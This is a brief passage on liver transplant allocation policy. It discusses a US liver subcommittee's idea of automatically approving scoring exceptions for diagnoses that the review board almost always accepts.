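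If many such appeals succeed, the score should change for everyone with that condition. The US liver subcommittee has discussed a version of this. Its chair asked whether the network could automatically approve exceptions for diagnoses that the review board nearly always accepts. Patients would then get the extra points without needing a doctor to ask, and the board could spend its time on cases in doubt.
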